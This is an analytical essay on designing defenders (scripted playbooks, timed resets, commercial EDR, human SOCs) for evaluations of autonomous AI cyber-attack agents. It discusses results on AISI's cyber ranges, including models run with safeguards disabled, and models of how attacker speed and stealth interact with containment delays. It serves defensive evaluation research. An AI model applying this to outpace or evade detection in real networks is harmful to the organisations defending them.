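# Scripted playbooks and free-play human defenders in tests of AI attackers

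## What a defender adds to a test of an AI attacker

An AI attack agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the output and choose the next command. Governments and AI developers test these agents to learn how far they could get into an organisation's network. They usually run the tests in a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises or tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its ranges as controlled networks that mimic real-world systems. The agent receives a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps.

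Those steps are mostly the same as in a human intrusion. The agent scans the network to see which machines and services respond. It exploits a weakness to take over one machine, searches that machine for passwords or other credentials, and uses them to log in to other machines on the network. It repeats this until it has an account with enough privileges to reach the goal.

Some defences in real networks are in place whether or not an attack is under way, such as passwords, encryption and separation between parts of the network. Others respond to an attack. Detection means noticing signs of an intrusion and raising an alert. Containment means cutting off a compromised machine or account so the attacker can no longer use it. Much of this work is done with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records activity, raises alerts and can block activity or isolate the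 machine. Many organisations also have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the alerts and responds to intrusions.

An organisation can have all of this installed and still not react to an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends out red teams, groups of human testers who attack an organisation with its agreement to find weaknesses. CISA (2023) described an organisation with a mature security posture that never detected the red team, even when the team tried to trigger a response. The organisation in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) did find evidence of the team's early activity, but it failed to act promptly on malicious traffic, and the red team went on to compromise its domain. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on EDR and too little on protections in the network itself. Two cases are too few to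 show how common such lapses are, but they do show that an alert, a decision and an action are separate events, any of which can fail to happen.

### Two ranges with nobody on duty

The best-known public tests of AI attackers have not included a defender that reacts to the attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

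AISI acknowledged that the range had no active defenders and little defensive tooling, and that a model was not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI concluded from a success there that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once given access, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Scores continued to rise. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview had also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI again noted that these results did not show how the models would perform against defended enterprise systems.

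Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI published on 1 December 2026, partly closed the gap. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, helped to review the security architecture. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and machines of a Windows network, and a forest is a self-contained instance of it, so an attacker who controls the corporate systems does not automatically control the research systems. The protections included a dedicated workstation for privileged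 administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection.

Each model started on a Kali Linux machine, which comes with attack tools installed. It had a network connection but no domain credentials, and had to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. AISI had not planted a route to it, and TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* notes that the experts involved did not know of a complete one.

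Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and that all the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, at $429 per solve.

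So the network was harder to break into than The Last Ones, and the models broke in anyway. However, the range had automated endpoint protection but no SOC or incident response, human or AI. Of the caveats that Help Net Security lists from AISI's technical report, this one matters most here. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud identity service or real users.

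A fault in the range also helped the models. The router's configuration let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services and domain controllers (the servers that run Active Directory) without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. These runs therefore skipped the break-in from outside, which gives a real organisation some of its first chances to notice an intruder. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, described the resulting position as one of "assumed compromise". It plans a version with stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

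AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is a reasonable description of the model's capability, since better tooling, a larger budget or a human helper could all raise the results. But the findings don't set a floor on the odds of a successful intrusion into a staffed network, because the test had no security operations centre, which would lower those odds by an unknown amount. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

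### What a response would change

On a test range with no defender watching, a failed attempt uses up only some of the attacker's time and tokens, the units of text by which developers measure a model's use. An agent can scan every machine at full speed, try a thousand passwords or crash a service, and then carry on from where it was. The final score does not show whether the agent's route was stealthy or easy to detect.

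AISI observed that the Astra models got through Zero Energy by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. Help Net Security reports that none of AISI's earlier ranges had drawn out this behaviour, and the institute reads it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The behaviour could also be easy to detect, since experiments on live services tend to leave traces in logs and a median run lasted 15 hours or more. A SOC might have caught it in the first hour, or the traces might have gone unread, as in CISA's cases. The runs included no defenders, so they provide no evidence either way.

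A defender can also undo an attacker's progress. The Last Ones counts completed steps, which makes sense as long as the agent can't lose the access it has gained. Suppose that an agent has reached step 20 with a stolen administrator password and the defender then resets the password. The agent may be back at step 12, and it must now decide whether to look for another credential at once or go quiet for a while, a choice it would not face without a defender. AISI's own summary of the task, which Mathur quotes, is that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any team that is monitoring and responding. These are separate skills, since an agent could be fast but very bad at stealth, and a range without a defender measures neither of them.

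A defender's response can also help the attacker. For example, an administrator who logs in to a compromised machine to investigate may leave fresh credentials there for the intruder to take. The defender's effect on the attacker's score therefore varies with what the defender does and when, and shouldn't be treated as a fixed deduction.

### The defender as a policy

A defender policy is the rule, written or unwritten, for choosing a defender's next action based on what it has seen so far. Let o₁, o₂, … be the defender's observations (alerts, log entries, a phone call from an employee) and a₁, a₂, … its actions, where doing nothing counts as an action. At step t the defender has the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the policy π returns the next action, aₜ = π(hₜ). If the defender might act differently on the same history, as people do, π instead returns a probability for each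 possible action.

Every range has a defender policy in this sense, even a range with no defender. In The Last Ones, the policy is to do nothing, whatever happens. Zero Energy had a narrow policy. Software on a machine could block what it recognised as malicious there, but nobody connected events across machines.

The most important property of a policy is whether it uses the observations. A closed-loop defender's actions depend on what the current attacker does. An open-loop defender takes a fixed sequence of actions at set times, so aₜ depends only on t. In open-loop replay, those actions come from a recording of an earlier defence. However, a closed-loop defender can respond only to what its sensors detect. The organisation in CISA's 2023 report presumably had staff ready to respond to whatever they saw, but they saw nothing, so against that red team their policy was equivalent to the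 constant one.

The designs that testers use, or could use, can be roughly ordered by how much of the history the defender uses and how freely the defender may act on it.

| Design | What the next action depends on | Loop | What a second tester needs to repeat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed script | The clock | Open | The script and its timetable |
| Triggered playbook | The latest alert or alerts | Closed | The playbook and the detection rules that trigger it |
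| Commercial automation | Recorded activity, judged by a vendor's software | Closed | The same product version, settings and updates |
| Replay | The clock, following a recorded human defence | Open | The recording |
| Emulation | The history, through a model of human defenders | Closed | The model and its random settings |
| AI agent | The history, plus the agent's instructions | Closed | The same model version, instructions and tools |
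| Bounded human | Whatever the person sees, within limits on tools, authority, information or time | Closed | Comparable people under the same limits |
| Free human | Whatever the person sees or can find out | Closed | Comparable people, and some luck |

The triggered playbook in the table is scripted, because its author fixes every response before the run begins, but it is also closed-loop, because the attacker's behaviour determines which response fires. A scripted defender is therefore not necessarily open-loop. Replay is hard to place on any single scale. It is near the bottom of the table because its actions came from people using their full judgement, but those people were responding to a different attacker, and a recording, like a timer, does not respond to the present one.

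### Realism and repeatability

Testers want two things from a defender, and the table hints at how these can diverge. One is realism, which is how closely the defender's behaviour matches that of the real defenders the claim is about. A defender's realism therefore depends on the claim. The do-nothing policy of The Last Ones is a poor stand-in for a bank's round-the-clock SOC, but a fairly good one for the organisation that missed CISA's red team throughout. A script that isolates a machine one minute after every alert would be much too quick to represent that organisation, which had the evidence and did not act on it promptly.

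The rest of the range also affects realism. Zero Energy had no real users, so very little ordinary activity could have hidden the attacker. If a skilled SOC team defended that network, nearly everything unusual it saw would be the intruder. The team would probably look better than it does at work, where most of what it sees is harmless.

Repeatability is how closely another run, by the same tester or a different one, can reproduce the defender's behaviour. It is tempting to hear this as a promise that the whole run will come out the same. It won't. A run has at least three sources of variation, and its probability is a product over all the steps:

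P(run) = ∏ₜ α(attacker's action) × π(defender's action) × ε(network's reaction)

Each factor is conditional on what has happened so far. A tester who scripts the defender fixes the defender's factor π. The attacker's factor α stays random because a language model normally samples its output from a probability distribution. One different command early on can change the rest of an attack.

Run times in Zero Energy varied widely, even though the automated defences had the same design in every run and human defenders added no variation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and its slowest nearly 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid. A timed script that reset every administrator password at hour ten would be perfectly repeatable. But the fastest run would have finished before the reset and the median run would have met it partway through, so the same defence would have tested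 them quite differently.

The network's factor ε also needs to be specified exactly. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, tests models on real systems with their real defences in place, and those systems change from week to week. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular therefore ties every evaluation to a snapshot that records the exact challenges, system versions, set-ups, scoring rules and time. A test with a defender also needs to record the version of the EDR software (a variable in its own right), the alert thresholds, the delay before each response and the accounts that the defender may touch. No such snapshot exists for a human defender, because someone who has defended a range once knows it better the second time.

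Because whole runs don't repeat, the cleanest way to measure what a defender adds is to run the same attacker on the same range many times under the constant do-nothing policy and many times under π, then take the difference in success rates. This works only if the attacker sometimes wins when nobody responds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every undefended run of Zero Energy, so a SOC could not have lowered its score. The two Astra models succeeded often enough undefended that a SOC could have lowered their scores substantially.

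Small samples limit what such a comparison can detect. Twelve wins in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78%. If adding a defender cut GPT-6.2 Astra's wins from twelve to nine, the drop could easily be due to chance, but a drop to six would be hard to attribute to chance. The Last Ones has the same problem even without a defender, because each model gets ten attempts. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 completions to 6 between April and May could be due to chance alone.

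## Timed containment, resets and response playbooks

The simplest defender that reacts to an attack is a rule with five parts: a trigger, a delay, an action, a scope and an end state. For example, when the endpoint software raises a high-severity alert on a machine (trigger), the defender waits 30 minutes (delay), then cuts off network access (action) for that machine only (scope) until the run ends (end state).

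Every part involves a choice that can decide the outcome of a run. The tester has to set a severity threshold for the trigger and decide whether a second alert starts a second countdown. The delay can run from the attacker's command or from the alert, which may come minutes later. The action can be milder than isolation, such as ending one process, or harsher, such as wiping the machine. Scope matters most when the delay is long. An attacker that sets off an alert on a receptionist's computer may be on a file server half an hour later. Isolating the computer then does little to stop the attacker, unless the connection to the server runs through that computer. The end state matters too, because a real company needs its machines back, so a script that isolates them permanently is stricter than most real teams could be.

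### Clock rules and alert rules

A tester can also reset a machine, an account or the whole range every N hours, whatever has happened. Unlike an alert-driven rule, this clock-driven rule can disrupt an attacker that no sensor has detected, but whether it disrupts a given attack depends partly on luck.

Suppose a range resets every 24 hours and the attacker loses all its progress. If each run begins just after a reset, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy (15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security) finishes in time, but GPT-6 Astra's (42.6 hours) does not. A real intruder, however, arrives at a random point in the cycle. If resets happen every N hours, a run of length L, where L is shorter than N, finishes before the next reset with probability 1 − L/N, or about 36% for a 15.4-hour run. The 24-hour reset would therefore stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about two times in three if it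 starts at a random time, but never if it starts just after a reset. A tester could easily forget to report when the runs started.

A time limit on the whole run has much the same effect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ended every AI attacker's session on MHBench, an open-source platform, after 60 minutes, but set no limit on the professional ranges of the company CYBER RANGES. An attacker that needs 90 minutes to reach its goal fails under the 60-minute limit, just as it would if a defender wiped the range after an hour.

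### What a reset leaves behind

Reimaging a machine means wiping it and installing a clean copy of its software. This removes whatever the attacker installed there, but not what it stole or changed elsewhere. Stolen passwords and hashes still work until someone changes the passwords. The attacker also keeps its access to other machines and any accounts it created on a domain controller. The clean copy may well contain the weakness that let the attacker in, in which case it can repeat the exploit in minutes. It also still has its record of the run, including its map of the network and where it found credentials.

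Changing passwords doesn't stop malicious software that is already running, which may capture the new password at the next login, and open sessions may stay open. A tester who writes "reset" into a script therefore has to specify whether disks, memory, accounts, passwords, sessions and network rules are each restored. Restoring the entire range covers all of these, but the attacker keeps the information it has gathered.

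Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw a clean-up fail on a simulated enterprise network. Their defender was an AI agent running on alias2-mini, a small model. It detected the attacker ten times faster than a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it removed malware, which the larger model had not done. But it did not change the credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Because the defender made both mistakes in the same scenario, it is unclear how much of the loss was due to the unchanged credentials.

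### Playbooks written for machines

A response playbook combines many such rules into a procedure. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* defines a format for playbooks that software can read and run. CACAO stands for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations. OASIS, an industry standards body, published version 2.0 in November 2023 as a committee specification, a stage short of a full OASIS Standard.

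The core of a CACAO playbook is its workflow, a set of steps that run in sequence or in parallel, with conditions, loops and calls to other playbooks. Each step can name one step to run next if it succeeds and another if it fails. A step can also have a delay, in milliseconds, and a timeout after which it counts as failed. A shared vocabulary covers the usual actions, such as disconnecting a compromised system, blocking network traffic, reimaging a system and reopening network access. The playbook also lists its targets, which set the scope. The start step has no field for the alert that should trigger the playbook, so a tester has to specify that separately.

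The format helps with repeatability because two laboratories can check that they are using the same playbook. Each version has its own combination of identifier and modification time, any change to the contents requires a new modification time, and the author can sign the file digitally.

Tests that use the same playbook may still end up with different defenders. OASIS lets each implementation decide when a step has succeeded or failed, which determines the next step. The specification requires software to observe a step's timeout but only recommends that it wait out the step's delay. A step can also be an instruction to a person, such as looking up an address in the logs, and then the playbook's speed depends on whoever is on duty.

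### How far teams follow their playbooks

Schlette and colleagues, in *Do You Play It by the Books?* (2024), studied what playbooks contain and how organisations use them. They collected 1,221 playbooks from 14 sources, mostly vendors of security automation software. They also surveyed 147 practitioners and interviewed nine security professionals.

The collected playbooks had a median of 10 steps, and on average about 97% of the steps were automated. Only 5.5% of the 16,821 steps were countermeasures, such as blocking an address, quarantining a machine or resetting an account. The others looked up information, handled tickets, reformatted data or chose the next step. In playbooks that included a countermeasure, investigation and ticketing steps usually came first. A test script that goes straight from alert to isolation therefore leaves out most of a typical playbook, including the steps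 used to decide whether isolation is needed.

These playbooks also differ from the ones organisations use. In the survey, 77% of respondents had playbooks as text and only 39% had them as code. *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation* (Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats structured playbooks as something organisations have yet to adopt. Of Schlette's respondents, 40% used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of them had modified those playbooks.

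Schlette and colleagues conclude that organisations do "play it by the books", though each decides what its playbooks contain. They base this on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Nobody observed the practitioners during an incident, so the study doesn't measure how often teams skip, reorder or delay steps.

The interviews suggest that teams depart from the routine in serious cases. One professional said that at times you have to act without explicit permission. Some organisations handle attacks on critical systems "off-process". Another interviewee's team investigates for longer when it suspects a sophisticated attacker, because there is more to find out. A real team might therefore watch a capable AI attacker for hours, whereas a scripted defender in a test would isolate the machine after 30 minutes.

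### A scripted defender against human attackers

In *Use of Cyber Attack and defense agents in Cyber Ranges*, Yamin and Katt (2022) built a scripted attacker and a scripted defender and used both in exercises with people. They described each agent's behaviour in an execution plan, a tree with goals at the top, yes/no conditions in the middle and commands at the bottom. They translated the plan into Datalog, a logic programming language, to check before the exercise whether the agent could reach its goal and what information it lacked.

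The defender's goals are to detect and deny. It runs on the machine it protects and reads the Windows security logs. It works from a simple file that pairs attacker actions with reactions. When a log entry matches a listed action, the defender runs the paired command, which might end a malicious process or turn off remote desktop connections. If it detects an attack with no listed reaction, it runs a general command, such as closing the port. It takes no action if it detects nothing. It can also add entries to its file during a run, for instance after tracing an attempt on a protected document back to the process responsible. A tester who wants the same defender every time must restore the file between runs.

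Yamin and Katt tested the defender in two exercises, in which each group of participants attacked its own copy of an 11-machine network. Two machines had the same vulnerabilities, but only one ran the defender, which the groups didn't know about. In a 48-hour qualifying round for Norway's national cyber security team, three of five groups broke into the undefended machine and one broke into the defended one. In a two-week exercise on a university course, eight of 17 groups broke into the undefended machine and two broke into the defended one. No group in either exercise altered a file on the defended machine that would have earned them extra points.

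The comparison is good because both machines were on the same network, and the fall in successful groups from 11 of 22 to 3 of 22 is large. But all three successful groups used a vulnerability that the defender's file didn't cover, so how well such a defender does depends heavily on whether its author foresaw the attack. Zero Energy had no planted route, so an author would have had to guess which attacks to cover. The groups were also human, so the result is not a success rate for an AI attacker.

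Yamin and Katt themselves consider the defender unsuitable for real systems because it closes a port or service without analysing what else that affects. On a range with no real users, the defender loses nothing by doing this, so it looks better than it is.

Their scripted attacker did in about 10 minutes what took human teams about 50 hours. This is weak evidence of skill, since its instructions named the targets and the exploits. However, it shows how much a fixed delay can vary relative to the length of an attack. A 30-minute delay is 1% of the human teams' time and three times as long as the scripted attacker's whole attack.

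### Thirty minutes against a fast attacker

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an attacker's speed interacts with a containment delay. An attack needs 20 actions, one after another. Each raises an alert with probability 0.05 when it finishes, independently of the others. Containment ends the attack 30 minutes after the first alert. If containment and the last action happen at the same moment, the defender wins.

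At 10 minutes an action, the attack takes 200 minutes. An alert on action 17, at minute 170, leads to containment at minute 200, just in time, but an alert on action 18 comes too late. The attacker therefore wins if the first 17 actions raise no alert, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. If the attacker speeds up to 2 minutes an action, with no change in its stealth or choices, the attack takes 40 minutes, and containment comes too late unless one of the first 5 actions raises an alert. The attacker's chance of winning rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

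In general, if an attack has n actions of t minutes each and the delay is D, the first m actions must be silent, where

m = ⌊n − D/t⌋, or 0 if this is negative,

and the attacker wins with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the chance of an alert per action. The brackets mean rounding down. The table gives the result for a range of delays.

| Delay after first alert | Attacker wins at 10 minutes an action | Attacker wins at 2 minutes an action |
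|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 38% | 46% |
| 30 minutes | 42% | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 49% | 100% |
| 120 minutes | 66% | 100% |
| 240 minutes | 100% | 100% |

An attacker's speed makes no difference if the defender responds instantly or if the delay is longer than the slower attack, but it matters a great deal for delays in between. In a test with a one-hour delay, the fast attacker would appear to beat the defender every time, while with no delay the two attackers would appear equal.

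The most doubtful assumption is that both attackers are equally likely to raise an alert with each action. A faster attacker could raise more, since a burst of logins stands out more than the same logins spread over a day. But with the 30-minute delay, the fast attacker would keep some advantage until its chance of an alert per action rose from 5% to about 16%.

### Minutes, actions or tokens

An AI attacker's speed depends partly on inference speed, which is how quickly the computers running the model return its output. The same model could take 2 minutes per action on fast hardware and 10 on a busy server. A timer set in minutes therefore measures the hardware along with the model. A slow scan or a fault in the range also uses up the attacker's time, so the tester needs a rule for when to pause the timer.

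The tester could instead trigger containment after a set number of attacker actions, say three after the first alert. The attacker in the example then wins 42% of the time at any speed. This compares two models' stealth more fairly, but real defenders don't time their response by counting an intruder's commands. The tester also has to define an action. If each command counts as one, an agent that runs a script to try 50 machines has used one action, while an agent that tries them one by one has used 50.

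A timer that counts tokens ties the delay to how much the model reads and writes. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at roughly 79,000 a minute. At that rate, a 30-minute delay would be about 2.4 million tokens. A model that reasons at length before each command would run fewer commands before containment, even if it is quick. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens represents different amounts of text for different companies' models.

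Counting tokens instead of hours would probably have made little difference to the comparison between the two Astra models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. That is a little over $9 an hour. The median figures come to about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. If both models cost the same per token, GPT-6 Astra took longer mainly because it needed more tokens, so a token timer would have penalised it about as much as a clock.

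Whether a timer counts minutes, actions or tokens matters when an attacker uses several agents at once. On the CYBER RANGES networks, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a lead agent that decided how many other agents to start. Five agents working in parallel get through roughly five times as many actions and tokens in 30 minutes as one agent does, so they gain an advantage if the timer counts minutes rather than actions or tokens.

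Minutes are the right unit for a claim about real networks, because responders work in real time and a fast attacker has an advantage over them. When using minutes, the tester should report the inference speed and the number of parallel agents as part of the attacker's set-up. A count of actions is better for a claim that one model is stealthier than another, provided the tester defines an action strictly.

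### Choosing a realistic delay

A tester can set the length of a scripted delay from published response times, which measure the time from an alert to containment. Published breakout times, which measure the time from an attacker's first access to its first move to another machine, can help the tester check whether the attacker on the range moves at a realistic pace. Setting the delay from breakout times would be a mistake, because they measure the speed of past attackers, not of defenders.

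The figures often cover a different interval from the one in the script. Yamin and Katt cite a 2019 IBM figure of 206 days for the average time to detect a data breach. That figure is old, and it covers the time before anyone notices the attack, so using it as the delay after an alert would produce a defender that never acts during a test. Schlette's interviewees said that their service agreements specify when work on a case must start but set no definite time for closing it. An agreed 15-minute start therefore gives only the first part of the delay, and the tester still has to add time for investigation, approval and containment.

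Averages also leave out some cases. An average breakout time includes only intruders who reached a second machine, and an average response time includes only alerts that someone responded to. A realistic script has to allow for very long delays, and sometimes for no response at all, as in CISA's red-team cases.

A script with a fixed delay can perform differently from a team even when the delay matches the team's true average. Suppose a team contains nine intrusions in ten within 10 minutes of the first alert, but takes 210 minutes to contain the tenth because it happens at night. The average is 30 minutes, the same delay as in the example. The attacker that takes 10 minutes an action beats this team 44% of the time and a script with a fixed 30-minute delay 42% of the time. The attacker that takes 2 minutes an action beats the script 77% of the time but the team only 52% of the time, because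 most of the team's responses are fast enough to catch it.

It is better to draw the defender's delay for each run at random from a realistic distribution of response times. The tester can fix the list of delays in advance and use it for every model, which keeps the defender repeatable.

If containment ends the attack and the attacker has no hint that it's coming, the tester doesn't need to run the timer. The attacker behaves the same way up to the moment of containment, so the logged alert times from an undefended run are enough to work out who would have won under any delay. One set of undefended runs then gives the attacker's success rate for every delay from zero to several days, and readers can look up the delay that matches their own organisation. This doesn't work if the attacker can carry on after losing a machine, or knows about the timer and plans around it, because its later actions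 then depend on the defence.

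## Commercial automated response as the opponent

A tester can install a commercial EDR product as the defender instead of writing one. These products include automatic responses, and real organisations use them, so a test against one has an obvious claim to realism. The automated endpoint protection in Zero Energy was a defender of roughly this kind. Evidence from Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used product that covers machines, accounts, email and cloud applications, suggests that such a product is not as repeatable as a script, even though no person is involved.

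### From telemetry to action

Telemetry is the activity that an EDR product records, such as programs starting and accounts logging in. When some of it matches a suspicious pattern, the product raises an alert, groups related alerts into an incident and may respond without waiting for a person.

The simplest automatic responses in Microsoft Defender are its 19 attack surface reduction (ASR) rules. Each covers a type of behaviour common in malware, such as an Office document starting another program. Microsoft lists four main settings for a rule: off, block, audit (log the behaviour but allow it) and warn (block it unless the user overrides). An ASR rule acts on a single event as it happens, like a scripted playbook with no delay.

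Automated Investigation and Response (AIR) starts with an alert and, according to Microsoft, mimics the steps of a security analyst. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that full automation lets the software act on anything it judges malicious, while semi-automation holds some actions until a person approves them.

Microsoft lists automatic attack disruption as a separate capability. According to Microsoft, it combines signals from many sources into one high-confidence incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains or disables them. After it contains a user account, other machines can block that account's logins, file requests and remote commands.

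Microsoft has published a timed example of an automatic response at QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines flagged a malicious download at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation of the machine at 09:25:02 and completed it at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection. Microsoft picked this case, and its timeline shows that the user had opened the malicious file by 09:22, before the 128 seconds began.

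Even so, two minutes is much faster than the 30-minute delay in the previous section's invented example. With a 128-second delay, the attacker that takes 2 minutes per action would win about 40% of the time instead of 77%. But that example assumes that the first alert always leads to containment. Microsoft Defender isolates a machine only when it reaches a high-confidence verdict, and Microsoft says about 99% of these verdicts are correct (99% precision). Precision doesn't measure how many real attacks reach the confidence threshold, and an attacker that stays below it may set off alerts without meeting any response.

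### What the customer sets and what the vendor controls

Customers can change a good deal of this, but not the judgement at the centre of it.

| Part of the defence | The customer sets | Microsoft controls |
|---|---|---|
| ASR rules | Each rule's mode, and files or folders to exclude | Which behaviour matches a rule |
| Investigation and containment | The automation level for each group of machines, accounts and addresses to exclude, and when to release a contained machine or account | How the software correlates alerts, how confident it must be and which action it selects |
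| Updates | Which Defender products to install, and whether they stay up to date | New detection data, new engine versions and new kinds of response |
| Records | Which logs to collect | Which events the logs include, and how they group and time them |

A tester who wants a person to approve every response might choose the semi-automation setting, but Microsoft says attack disruption still acts without approval at that level. To exclude a group of machines from automatic containment, the customer has to select "no automated response" for that group.

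Reporting that a test used the default settings is also not enough, because defaults can change and two such reports could describe different defenders. An undated notice on Microsoft's *auto investigation & remediation* page announced a change of default from semi-automation to full automation for customers who had opted in to previews.

### An automated attacker against Microsoft Defender

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attacker against Microsoft Defender and worked out which part of the product caused each block. They were mainly interested in AI agents that choose a product's settings, but their data also show how the product itself behaves as an opponent.

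The test network was a version of Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable practice lab. It had eight machines in two Active Directory forests: three domain controllers, three other Windows servers, a Windows workstation and a Linux machine. The attacker was NodeZero, a commercial product that carries out multi-step penetration tests by itself. One test took an hour or two.

Prinos and Brush ran four pairs of experiments. Each pair began with a baseline test, before any agent had changed the settings. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, then worked separately from that baseline. Each model received the records of the last test and chose new settings, and then NodeZero attacked again. This cycle continued until no candidate settings were left. There were 20 tests in all, four baselines and 16 later tests, although one passage of the paper gives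 19 later tests.

| Pair | Model choosing the settings | Tests after baseline | ASR blocks | Containment blocks | Containment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 14 | 794 | 98.3% |
| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 12 | 607 | 98.1% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 762 | 99.3% |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 3 | 1,563 | 99.8% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 28.6% |
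| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 6 | 17 | 73.9% |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 85.7% |
| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 1 | 0 | 926 | 100% |

Prinos and Brush attribute the containment blocks to AIR, which by their count produced between 28.6% and 100% of all blocks, depending on the experiment. The lowest share comes from an experiment with only seven blocks. Microsoft attributes the same types of event to attack disruption, not AIR. In either case, the containment blocks came from the vendor's automation rather than from rules the agents had chosen.

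The shares exaggerate the difference between the two layers because the log counts them differently. Microsoft says a containment event records an attempt that the software blocked after containing an account, not the decision to contain it. An attacker that keeps retrying from one contained account can therefore generate hundreds of events from a single decision. Microsoft also says ASR events appear only once an hour for each process, so a rule that stops the same process 50 times in an hour is counted once.

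The ASR rules also had little chance to affect the results. The agents never used more than two of the 19. One rule stops programs from stealing passwords from the Windows process that holds them. Microsoft calls this rule redundant when the Windows setting LSA protection is on, and the agents always turned that setting on in the same round as they set the rule to block. Prinos and Brush had also disabled cloud-delivered protection, which Microsoft describes as critical to ASR rules. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of what a full set of rules would achieve.

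A more basic gap is that the paper reports blocks and detections but not how often NodeZero reached a goal. A block may end an attack or just make the attacker switch to another account. In nearly every case, Microsoft Defender contained the account that NodeZero had taken over first, but not the other accounts NodeZero controlled, including administrator accounts. The experiments therefore don't show how much the product lowers an attacker's chance of success.

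Both authors work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero and has a commercial interest in showing that organisations need to test their defences. They also used only one lab, one attacker and one defensive product, and leave open whether the results would hold for other products or for attackers built on language models. The problems they found in the product's records are easier to trust because Microsoft's own documentation describes several of them.

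### Why the same product is not the same defender

In early trials, several NodeZero tests in a row returned almost no results. Alerts from previous tests had accumulated and raised the machines' risk scores. Microsoft Defender then contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions before they could produce any telemetry. Defender was still responding to the earlier attacks, so a tester who looked at only one of these tests might wrongly conclude that it had stopped NodeZero without the help of earlier alerts.

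The first section wrote a defender's next action as aₜ = π(hₜ), where hₜ is the history since the run began. For this product, a better description is

aₜ = πᵥ(H, hₜ),

where H is everything that remains from before the run and v is the vendor's version of the product that day. A tester can clear some of H but has little control over v.

Prinos and Brush report two baseline tests with the same settings. The log recorded 111 containment events on 18 May and 991 on 20 May, about nine times as many. They present this rise as a change in the product's autonomous behaviour, but leftover alerts could also explain it, because they did not introduce a full clean-up between tests until after Pair 2. The order is also uncertain. Their results table assigns the 991 events to Pair 1 and the 111 to Pair 2, so either they did not number the pairs by date or the count fell instead of rising.

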